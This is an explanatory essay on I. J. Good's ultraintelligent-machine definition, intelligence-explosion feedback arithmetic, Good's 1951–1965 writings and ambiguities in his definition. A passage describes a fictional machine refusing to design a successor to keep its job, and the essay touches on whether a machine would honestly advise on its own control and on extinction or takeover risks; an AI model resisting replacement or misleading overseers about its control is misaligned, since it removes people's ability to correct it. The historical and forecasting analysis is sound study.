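# Good's ultraintelligent machine and whether machines could match all human inventive capacity

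## Invention, inventive capacity and loops that feed on themselves

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would follow once machines could design machines better than themselves. The term comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that human intelligence would then fall far behind and that people would not need to invent anything else.

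Good's claim raises two questions: whether the machine must outperform each inventor individually or all inventors working together, and whether a machine that capable would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something that machines cannot supply.

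### The steps of invention

An inventor chooses a problem, has an idea for solving it, works the idea out into a design, tests the design, and then produces the result in a form others can use. In practice, inventors go back and forth between these steps. After a failed test, they often try a new idea or choose a different problem.

A faster computer chip might begin with engineers noticing that their current chips lose time moving data to and from memory. One of them thinks of a new arrangement, and the team draws up the full layout and runs simulations and trial chips. A factory then manufactures the chip in quantity. Having the idea takes mostly thought, but testing and manufacture also need equipment, materials and time, and a cleverer engineer does not make the factory run faster.

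How long the whole sequence takes depends on the invention. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a range for inventions that improve AI. A successor to the current method of printing the finest chips takes decades. A better way of pretraining a model (the long first stage of its training) takes months. A better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, may take seconds.

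A good idea that gets stuck at a later step doesn't contribute to the inventions that follow. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses the term "operational closure" for the share of a possible gain that survives from proposal to working successor system. A highly autonomous machine can have low closure, because its designs may fail evaluation or never reach the next system. Closure can also be high in a laboratory where people check and adopt machine-made designs, if they do so efficiently.

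### Inventive capacity

Inventive capacity is the rate at which a person, a community or a stock of machines can produce useful new designs and ideas. For one person it depends on skill, tools, working hours and the difficulty of the remaining problems. An engineer whose ability never changes will produce fewer useful designs a year once the easy ones have been found.

A community's capacity differs from the sum of its members' capacities. People duplicate one another's work and spend time on coordination, so twice as many researchers working at once usually produce less than twice as much. If each doubling of staff multiplies output by 1.7, eight times the staff produces about 4.9 times the output. But members also divide the work and build on each other's results, so they can complete inventions that none of them could manage alone.

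How a single machine compares with the community also depends on the community's size. A machine with ten times the capacity of a good engineer would far surpass any one engineer, but in an industry that employs 10,000 good engineers it would, on a simple count, add a tenth of one percent to the industry's capacity.

But machine labour can grow in ways that human labour cannot. Ord models the amount of machine labour as the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the software's efficiency in using it. If a laboratory runs 1,000 machine researchers and then halves the computation each one needs, the same hardware can run 2,000. Hyperdimensional's 2026 newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each leading AI laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

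That forecast counts machines, and the count can be a misleading guide to their output. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a pessimistic scenario in which engineers build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Under a logarithmic rule, going from one machine to ten adds as much output as going from 100,000 to a million. Yudkowsky does not endorse the scenario, but it is coherent, and it shows the need to measure what machines produce as well as count them.

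### Gain per round

Some inventions increase the capacity to invent. For example, a better chip speeds up the simulations engineers use to design the next one. How much this feedback matters depends on the gain per round, which is the number of further units of improvement that each unit leads to.

Start with 100 units of improvement, and let each unit lead to 0.5, 1 or 2 further units in the following round.

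| Gain per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 199.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 102,300 |

With a gain of 0.5, the additions shrink towards zero and the total never passes 200. With a gain of 1, every round adds 100 units. With a gain of 2, each addition is twice the one before, and the total grows without limit for as long as the gain holds.

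A gain below 1 can still be useful. The final total is the starting amount divided by one minus the gain, so a gain of 0.9 turns 100 units into 1,000 and a gain of 0.99 turns them into 10,000. Such feedback may look impressive for many rounds before it dies away.

Yudkowsky introduces the same arithmetic with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. While that average was below 1, each adjustment of the pile raised the neutron level, which then flattened out. At 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after about 14 doublings, or a rise of some 16,000-fold.

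The climb was slow enough to control only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a figure of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. So the gain determines whether a process keeps going, and the length of each round strongly affects its speed. Yudkowsky says plainly that the pile is an illustration, not an argument about minds. Unlike uranium, an intelligent system might look for ways around an obstacle.

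In research, each advance may leave harder problems behind it, so gains in productivity have to outpace the rising difficulty. Burtsev's "reproduction number" for AI research divides the feedback that gets through by the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. Suppose that a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3 percent, that half of this survives the later steps, and that the same improvement makes the next advance 2 percent harder. The reproduction number is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75, and the effect fades over successive development cycles. If all of the 3 percent survived, the number would be 1.5 and the effect would compound, though not necessarily forever, because in Burtsev's model a number above 1 can fall back below it as the remaining problems get harder.

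Burtsev also shows that a community can amplify its own progress even if none of its members does so alone. Suppose each of two laboratories turns a unit of improvement into 0.6 further units at home and 0.6 at the other laboratory. Alone, either would turn 100 units into 60, then 36, and so on, and the total would level off at 250. Together they turn 100 units into 120, then 144, and each later round is larger still. A forecaster who measured each laboratory separately would miss this growth.

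A self-reinforcing loop is a process in which inventions raise the capacity to invent enough to keep progress accelerating without added human effort. The more common phrase, "recursive self-improvement", is less exact. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for improvement without human involvement.

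### One-off gains, exponential growth and rising growth rates

A one-off gain is a rise in the speed of progress that does not lead to further rises. If machines made invention ten times as fast and did nothing else, every year would bring what used to be a decade of progress, but the pace would not increase again. A fading loop also ends at a higher, steady speed. If a new tool makes invention 10 percent faster, and the knock-on gains are 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, invention settles at about 20 percent above its old speed.

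Under exponential growth, the quantity rises by the same percentage in each equal period. A gain of 2 produces this kind of growth when all rounds take the same time, because the total roughly doubles every round. The growth is fast, but one can plan around it because the doubling time stays constant.

The growth rate can also rise. Ord considers a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If this pattern continued for a year, the measure would end at about 310 times its starting value, compared with about three times at a constant 10 percent a month.

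A rising rate can come from larger gains in each round or from shorter rounds. Ord describes a simple model of the second kind, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Machine researchers double the speed of computers. This doubles their own speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. In the model, computer speed becomes infinite after four years, even though each round only doubles it.

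Nobody should expect that from real machines, and Ord doubts that anyone working on such models does. Training a model or making a chip takes some minimum time, so rounds of improvement eventually stop getting shorter. If each round still brings the same proportional improvement, growth then becomes exponential, though perhaps far faster than human researchers could sustain. It levels off as room for improvement runs out. A period of rising growth rates may therefore be one stage in a longer process. In their economic work, Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Good meant only a rapid and very large rise.

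Economists also put their dividing line at 1, but they measure something different, so the two scales are easy to confuse. Cunningham and colleagues ask by what percentage the pace of discovery rises when the level of technology rises by 1 percent. Suppose technology stands at 100 and improves by 10 a year, or 10 percent, and its level then doubles to 200.

- If the answer is 1, the pace doubles to 20 a year. Growth is still 10 percent, so it is exponential.
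- If the answer is 2, the pace quadruples to 40 a year and growth has risen to 20 percent.
- If the answer is 0.5, the pace rises only to about 14 a year and growth has fallen to 7 percent.

On this scale, 0.5 means that technology keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls, whereas a gain per round of 0.5 means that the total stops growing.

A claim that machine intelligence is growing exponentially also means little without a stated scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Ord points out that the same record is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

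### Why forecasters care

METR's researchers have to judge the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet, so they want to know whether capabilities will accelerate. A one-off gain moves every date on a forecast closer, while a rising growth rate also shortens the gaps between dates, leaving less time to study one generation of machines before a much stronger one arrives.

A rising growth rate also increases a leader's relative advantage. Suppose a developer follows six months behind a rival. If both grow at a constant 10 percent a month, the rival's level stays about 1.8 times the developer's. If growth instead starts at 10 percent a month and rises by 10 percentage points each month, the ratio reaches about 54 after the rival's first year. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of the process, since it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*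 (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) covers the wider consequences of AI that compresses a century of technological progress into a short time, including new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy.

Even a one-off gain could be dangerous if it were large. Ord warns that in the tenfold case, safety research and public deliberation might not speed up along with everything else.

Forecasters disagree about which kind of growth to expect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation that assumes machines do all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. In that simulation, growth became infinite within six years. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably will not set off an explosion, though he still takes the possibility seriously. METR's researchers cannot rule out a long and rapid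 acceleration.

Fast progress alone will not show whether research is amplifying itself. Burtsev notes that more money, computing power or human effort can also speed it up, and that a loop that has only just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time. Forecasters need to estimate the gain per round and how quickly the remaining problems get harder, using data from several development cycles. They also need to know how long a round takes, which Ord suggests governments could require leading laboratories to report.

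## 1951 to 1965: how Good arrived at his definition

Good worked towards his definition for about fourteen years, and his idea of the machine changed over that time. In 1951 he had in mind a machine that could write its own programs. By the end of the decade he wanted one good enough to design a better machine, and in 1965 he defined the ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every person in every intellectual activity.

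### A codebreaker who thought in odds

Good was born Isadore Jacob Gudak in December 1916 and took his degree at Jesus College, Cambridge, according to organism.earth's *Irving John Good*. During the Second World War he worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, alongside the mathematician Alan Turing, who had already worked out what a general-purpose computer could do in principle. When the 1965 essay appeared, Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and died in 2009.

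Good was a Bayesian statistician. Bayesians start with a probability for a claim, which may be a personal judgement, and revise it as evidence comes in. According to an extract from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, published by Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. He treated machines in the same way, putting odds on his forecasts and arguing that a very small chance of success could justify a very large budget.

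### Machines that outdo their makers

Others had already asked what would follow if machines became cleverer than their makers. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's 1951 warning that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing thought people would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments.

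In 1952, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch took up a proposal by John von Neumann. Simple machines can only make things simpler than themselves, but McCulloch argued that this limit disappears once a machine is complex enough. Such a machine could pick up parts from its surroundings, assemble a copy of itself and put its own program into the copy. Since it could also learn, it could make machines better adapted to their environment than it was. This comes close to Good's later argument, although a better adapted machine is not necessarily more intelligent.

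In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby compared intellect with muscle. People had used engines far stronger than their own bodies for over a century, and Ashby thought recent work had made it possible to build machines whose "synthetic" intellectual powers would surpass those of their makers by as much.

Good first remarked on the subject in the same year as Turing's warning. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming". Programming then meant writing step-by-step instructions for a calculation. A machine that could write its own instructions could take on new tasks without a human programmer.

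Good didn't specify in that sentence how well the machine would have to program. By the late 1950s compilers were turning formulas into machine instructions, and hardly anyone thought this made computers superior to people. Still, when Good wrote in 1962 about an explosive development in science, he cited this page of the review as one of two places where he had raised the idea before.

### Good enough to design the next machine

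He had also raised it in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave to IBM researchers in New York State in December 1958. Most of the lecture was about the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to train to recognise shapes. Good was lukewarm about it. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and the experimental results were hard to find. Good listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions, since it had brought publicity and a grant of $100,000.

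Near the end he turned to much larger machines. Once engineers had designed one that was "good enough", perhaps for $100 million, they could use it to design an even better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

"Good enough" here means able to design a better machine, even if the machine doing the designing is very bad at chemistry or poetry. Good did not say how much better the new machine had to be, or whether it could in turn design one that improved on it by as much.

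Good did describe how a machine might improve itself. He defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to work better. A system might also improve the way it makes those changes, which he called learning "of type II", and so on to higher levels. But the machine would need some way to tell whether a change was an improvement. Statisticians already had a measure of how well clusters of points were separated. Good thought a measure for more general problems would be much harder to find, and suggested that machines should at least favour simple hypotheses. An inventing machine has the same difficulty judging its own designs.

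Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He therefore thought that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

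The short transition depends on smaller machines being of little use. If they are useful, people will build and sell them for years before anyone reaches the critical size, and the change will be more gradual. Good himself soon described useful machines below that size.

### From a lizard to a baby Newton

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the 1962 collection *The Scientist Speculates*, Good set out the steps by which engineers might build a machine that could design its successor. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but a further "small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton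 and better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Evolutionary time is a doubtful guide to engineering difficulty. Good remarked that a small lizard cannot play draughts, but computers could already play it, so machines were not acquiring abilities in the order that animals had. It is easier to believe that the last step, from a baby to a baby Newton, would take few extra resources, since Newton's brain presumably took about as much material as anyone else's.

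In a note, Good wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, would have organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. Such problems would explain why people in general are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as that a human body can only carry so large a head before becoming top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine.

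Good expected an "explosive development in science" once the educated machine got to work, with giant strides every month in medicine and other pressing fields. In a note, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". By this definition, a single large increase in speed would count as an explosion, even if the speed then stopped rising.

The 1962 essay also bears on whether one machine has to outdo one inventor or a whole community of them. Good expected the machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one. If they did, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. He thought they would organise themselves in a hierarchy and find something better than "the slow medium of speech" that human committees rely on. On that view a thousand linked machines could count as one, and comparing it with a single person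 would tell us little about how much it could invent. He wanted there eventually to be only one machine, under the control of the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

He allowed that machines might never get that far. Even if their intelligence had a ceiling, he wrote, they would be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by gifted human standards. These predictions do not fit well with his earlier guess that no mechanical brain would be really useful below the critical size. If there was a ceiling, he thought the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred men and women, but he considered it "odds on" that there was none.

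One of the book's editors was less confident and added a remark in brackets at the end of the essay. The editor suggested that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would need many years to make progress on them. Human scientists might even have an advantage in some fields, because they could draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had made no decisive progress in decades. It's a poor example, since there may be nothing there to discover. But the remark raises a real difficulty for Good's argument, because great intelligence does not guarantee fast progress when the problems are hard enough.

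### The bar rises

In April 1963 Good drafted the essay that is now dated 1965, using talks he had given the previous winter, and he amended it slightly in May 1964. He therefore described the ultraintelligent machine only a short time after the baby Newton, but the requirements differ a good deal. The new machine had to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that far surpassed Newton at physics but only matched Shakespeare at verse would not qualify.

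In the 1958 lecture, the machine only had to do one job well enough to produce a better machine. The essay set a much higher standard, requiring the machine to outclass everyone at everything, including design. Its definition therefore guarantees one step of the argument, that an ultraintelligent machine can design machines better than a human engineer can.

But if the lecture was right, the explosion could start well before any machine met the definition. A machine that designed computers better than any engineer but wrote dull essays might pass the 1958 test and fail the 1965 one. An observer who waited for an ultraintelligent machine before expecting an explosion would then be too late. The stricter 1965 test also leaves open whether a machine that outdid each person would outdo all of them together.

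Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition does not apply to the intelligence explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" happen either way. To meet the condition, the machine would have to be willing to give people honest advice on how to control it, and they would have to trust that advice before they had any control.

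Vernor Vinge later objected, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. This is a fair comment on the passage Vinge quoted, but Good had told his IBM audience in 1958 that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In the essay, people instead rely on the machine for advice.

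Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition".

### Bowden's objection and the price of genius

In August 1962, the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that nobody needed a machine merely as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to produce human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He considered it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

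The reply depends on ability rising steeply with cost. Two ordinary machines would give Bowden two expensive substitutes for people, but Good thought the same money spent on one machine would buy something no person could match. In 1962 he had expected the step from a baby to a baby Newton to add only a small percentage to the price. Now he allowed for double the price, but the machine had to go far beyond Newton, and there is no human brain of that ability from which to estimate the cost.

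A remark elsewhere in the essay shows how uncertain the guess was. Good cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and added that perhaps some whales were ultraintelligent. If they are not, tripling the number of neurons is not enough to produce ultraintelligence. The organisation of the brain must also matter, and Good had no way to quantify that.

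Bowden's objection has another weakness, which Good did not mention in his reply. People take about two decades to grow up and learn a profession, but engineers could copy a trained machine as soon as they had one that worked. A machine of ordinary ability might therefore be worth building if copies were cheap enough.

### The machine Good expected

Although Good said he would offer no blueprint, he had a fairly definite machine in mind. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. It would also need to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Designers might not need to know in detail how words carry meaning, because the network would "largely take care of it" if they chose its parameters correctly and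 connected it properly to its inputs and outputs.

Good explained how such a network could work by modifying a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a concept corresponds to the activity of a large assembly of neurons. In the lecture, Good had compared this with a way of indexing documents on punched cards. A clerk gives each index term its own random pattern of holes and punches the patterns for several terms on the same card, where they can overlap. Each hole can serve many terms, and mistakes are rare if the card has enough positions. In the same way, one neuron could take part in many assemblies, so a brain could hold far more concepts than if each concept had its own neuron.

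Good also argued that the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at once. He estimated that the human cortex had about five billion neurons and expected electronic parts to work perhaps a million times as fast. On a crude count, a machine would then need 5,000 parts working together to match the cortex neuron for neuron, and far more if each of a neuron's thousands of connections were counted separately. He was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may use much of its activity to guard against errors. Reliable electronic parts might need less.

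Good suggested connecting the artificial neurons with tiny short-range radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and closer tuning would make the connection stronger. Reinforcement would improve the tuning. Engineers did not take up the radios, but Good judged the general design well, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips and are trained on ordinary language.

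### Dates that failed

His predicted dates were much less accurate. In 1958 he again thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would arrive within the next hundred years. If it did, he guessed it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he named 1978, the central date of the same forecast. By 1965 he was more cautious and wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

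All three dates passed without such a machine. The 1958 forecast had the easiest target, which today's AI systems arguably meet, though decades after 1988. A factor of one and a half either way was a narrow range for something nobody had done. With a factor of four, Good's range would have run from 1963 to 2038.

His hardware forecasts were also too early. He wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors did not reach that speed until about 2000. He also expected that by 1980 people and machines working closely together would have achieved enough to attract large grants for further development. These forecasts suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they do not refute his argument for an intelligence explosion, which does not depend on a date.

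### What a megakeynes would justify

Good knew that the first machine would be very expensive, so he asked what it would be worth. He took as his unit the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world another writer had put at no less than 100,000 million pounds, or £10¹¹. That was roughly three years of Britain's national output at the time. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, and Good suggested a million times as much, a "megakeynes":

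£10¹¹ × 10⁶ = £10¹⁷

Good first imagined simulating a whole human nervous system at ten dollars per artificial neuron. This would cost a hundred billion dollars, or a little over a third of a "Keynes" (£10¹¹) at the exchange rate of the time. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, a "millikeynes" of £10⁸, and joked that even this might be hard to get without first building the machine.

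A project that costs £10⁸ and may win £10¹⁷ breaks even if its chance of success is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The online transcription of the essay gives Good's own figure for the chance as "108", with a note to check the superscript. A probability cannot be greater than 1, so the intended figure was probably 10⁻⁸, which would make the expected return ten times the outlay.

The expected return in this calculation comes almost entirely from the size of the prize. No one can tell by inspection whether a research project has one chance in a billion of succeeding or one in a trillion, but the difference determines whether it is worth funding. At one in a trillion, the expected return falls to £100,000, a thousandth of the outlay.

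Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do immense harm instead of immense good. If a working machine had a 49 percent chance of causing a loss of a megakeynes and a 51 percent chance of an equal gain, the expected value of success would fall to a fiftieth of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance of building the machine would rise to one in 20 million. On Good's figures, the spending would still be justified. But if the loss became more likely than the gain, the expected value would turn negative, and a better chance of building the machine would make the project worse.

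Good opened the essay with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, though he also mentioned that people might become redundant. Barrat reports that Good later came to suspect that "survival" in that sentence should be replaced by "extinction".

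## What the 1965 definition leaves open

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in one sentence and argued for an intelligence explosion in the next. Almost every phrase in the definition can mean more than one thing, and the strength of the argument depends on which meanings the reader chooses.

### "Far surpass"

Good did not specify how far a machine must surpass human intellect to count as ultraintelligent. It might do the work of two excellent engineers or of a million, though only the latter would transform an industry.

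Good also did not specify how the machine must surpass people. It could be faster, producing the same designs sooner. It could be better, finding designs a person would never find, however long they tried. Or many copies of it could work on many designs at once. One of these advantages cannot always make up for the lack of another, since a large number of mediocre poems is no substitute for a good one.

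Good's definition also sets no limit on what the machine may cost. The organisers of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group that studied Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, noted a similar ambiguity in "human-level", which may mean as good as a person at any price, or as good as a person at a person's price. A machine that outdoes every engineer but costs as much to run as 10,000 of them would meet Good's definition, though a company would do better to hire the engineers.

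The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, makes a similar point about mathematical geniuses with poor social skills. Good's definition largely avoids this objection because it requires the machine to surpass humans in every activity. A machine that is better than a person at both mathematics and social skill is ahead of that person, even if the two abilities can't be measured on a common scale.

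But the difficulty comes back when the machine designs a successor. If the successor is better at mathematics but worse at language, it is unclear whether it is a "better machine". This is a practical worry, since *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) warns that improving a general-purpose program in one area may reduce its performance in another.

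### "All the intellectual activities"

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formalizes Good's definition as a requirement that the machine's intelligence far surpass every human's in every intellectual domain, so a single exception disqualifies it. The paper also considers a world in which, for every activity where machines dominate people, such as chess, there is another where people dominate machines. No machine in that world would be ultraintelligent, even if machines did nearly all the engineering.

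Machines do not acquire skills evenly, so any machine that meets Good's condition will have passed most people in most activities long before it does. The reading group's organisers made this point about a lower standard. They expected the first machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill to be much better at many of them.

The definition also leaves open whether "activities" include work that only a team can do. Good counted the design of machines among the intellectual activities of a man. A single engineer can do design work, but no single engineer designs a modern processor. The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, says Intel uses giant teams of people and computers to design each new generation, with many hundreds of people working on each chip.

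If "design" means what one engineer contributes, an ultraintelligent machine will by definition contribute more. But the word could also mean producing the complete design, which no one person does, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the machine could do it. A machine that far surpassed every engineer at their own part could presumably do all the parts in turn, though it might take a very long time.

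### "Any man however clever"

"However clever" suggests ranking people individually, with the machine above the cleverest. Most later writers have read it this way. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) takes Good's term to mean any machine more intelligent than the smartest human.

Good did not say what equipment the clever man may use. He expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats might come from people and machines working in very close partnership. A mathematician could use a computer as "rough paper", a phrase Good credited to his colleague M. H. A. Newman. A chess player could do the same, adding imagination to the machine's speed and accuracy. A person with a powerful computer is much harder to surpass than one with a pencil, so the standard rises whenever the tools improve.

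Good thought the ultraintelligent machine might as well have a large conventional computer "at its beck and call" and an information-retrieval system costing several million dollars, because these would add little to the total price. A fair comparison between the machine and a person would let the person use them too.

### One machine or several

The definition refers to "a machine", but Good had already remarked in 1962 that whether tightly linked machines are one or several is a matter of definition. Among later writers, Muehlhauser and Helm discuss a single AI only "for simplicity" and allow that several might go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time. Yudkowsky prefers "agency" to "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development. This process can run through a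 combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, and does not require one program to rewrite its own code.

If a thousand linked machines count as one, a large enough network could easily surpass any person. But a thousand linked people should then count as one too, and Naam argues that companies such as Intel are already superhuman intelligences. Intel far surpasses any single engineer at designing chips. It also improves itself, because its engineers use its faster chips to design the next ones. Naam observed in 2010 that the growth of such companies tends to slow as they get larger.

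An organisation such as Intel can outdo every individual at designing machines, and use those machines to design more, without causing an intelligence explosion. This is good evidence that outdoing any one person is not enough to cause one. It is weaker evidence against an explosion in general, because Intel cannot redesign its engineers. Yudkowsky points out that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas a machine might use its gains that way.

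### Three readings

The individual reading, which fits Good's words best, requires the machine to surpass each individual person in every intellectual activity. The collective reading requires the machine, or all machines together, to equal or surpass what all people achieve by working together. The design-only reading requires only that the machine surpass people at designing machines. "People" has to include teams in this last reading, since teams design modern machines.

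| Example | Individual reading | Collective reading | Design-only reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine ten times as capable as the best person at everything | Yes | No, because it falls far short of all people together | No, because a team of 1,000 designers outdoes it |
| Ten billion machines of ordinary professional ability that together match what all people achieve | No, because the best people outdo each machine | Yes | No, because they only equal human design teams |
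| A system that designs computers and AI better than any human team and can do nothing else | No | No | Yes |

If the design-only reading compared a machine with individual designers, the machine in the top row would satisfy it too. Enough copies of that machine would satisfy all three readings.

The collective reading sets a standard that a population of machines can reach without any of them being brilliant. The discussion post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the physicist David Deutsch as seeing no reason to single out AI, because "we already have billions of humans". The post replies that digital minds would have advantages that people lack, including speed, easy copying and the ability to coordinate their goals. How much these advantages matter depends on how work divides among many inventors. Unlike Good's definition, later definitions of machine intelligence have used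 whole communities as their standard.

### A thousand engineers

Suppose that a new processor takes 1,000 engineers five years to design, or 5,000 person-years of work. A machine that is ten times as fast as an engineer, and otherwise the same, would need 500 years to design it alone. If the machine joined the engineers, the project would finish only about 18 days early, even though the machine far surpasses every one of them.

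A thousand copies of the machine could do 10,000 person-years of work in a year and would finish the processor in six months. A single machine would have to be 1,000 times as fast as an engineer to match the human team, and 10,000 times as fast to match the thousand copies.

All these figures are based on 1,000 workers doing exactly 1,000 times as much as one. If duplication and coordination mean that each doubling of staff multiplies output by only 1.7, as in the earlier example, 1,000 engineers achieve only about 200 times as much as one. A single engineer with the whole team's knowledge would then need about 1,000 years, and the tenfold machine about 100. That is much less than 500 years, but still about 20 times as long as the team takes.

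The same rule makes extra speed more valuable than extra workers. If the company hired 10,000 engineers instead of 1,000, the project would take about ten months, because the extra staff would get in one another's way. A thousand machines at ten times human speed would still take six months, because the team would be no larger than before and all its work, including coordination, would happen ten times as fast.

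Simple addition also ignores time spent waiting. If four of the five years are spent on design and the fifth on making and testing trial chips, the thousand machines will finish the design in about five months, but the whole project will take nearly a year and a half. Even infinitely fast machines would need a year for the trial chips. Some parts of the design may also have to be done one after another, and adding workers can't shorten that sequence.

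Good expected nobody to spend more than £100 million on the first machine. At that price, a thousand would cost £100 billion. Later copies should be cheaper, since nobody has to design them again. If the machine is a program that runs on ordinary computers, the main cost of each copy is the hardware.

Person-years are also a poor measure of a machine that is better rather than faster. If the processor depends on an idea that none of the 1,000 engineers would ever have, the team will never finish it, however many people join. A single machine that has the idea might finish it even if the whole community could not. This possibility is the strongest argument for Good's use of the individual reading. Its strength depends on how often progress requires a single idea that no person would have, rather than a great deal of ordinary work.

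### The argument in steps

Good's argument runs as follows when each step is written out:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design machines better than any person can.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can design a better one still, and so on.
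6. Machine intelligence therefore rises rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

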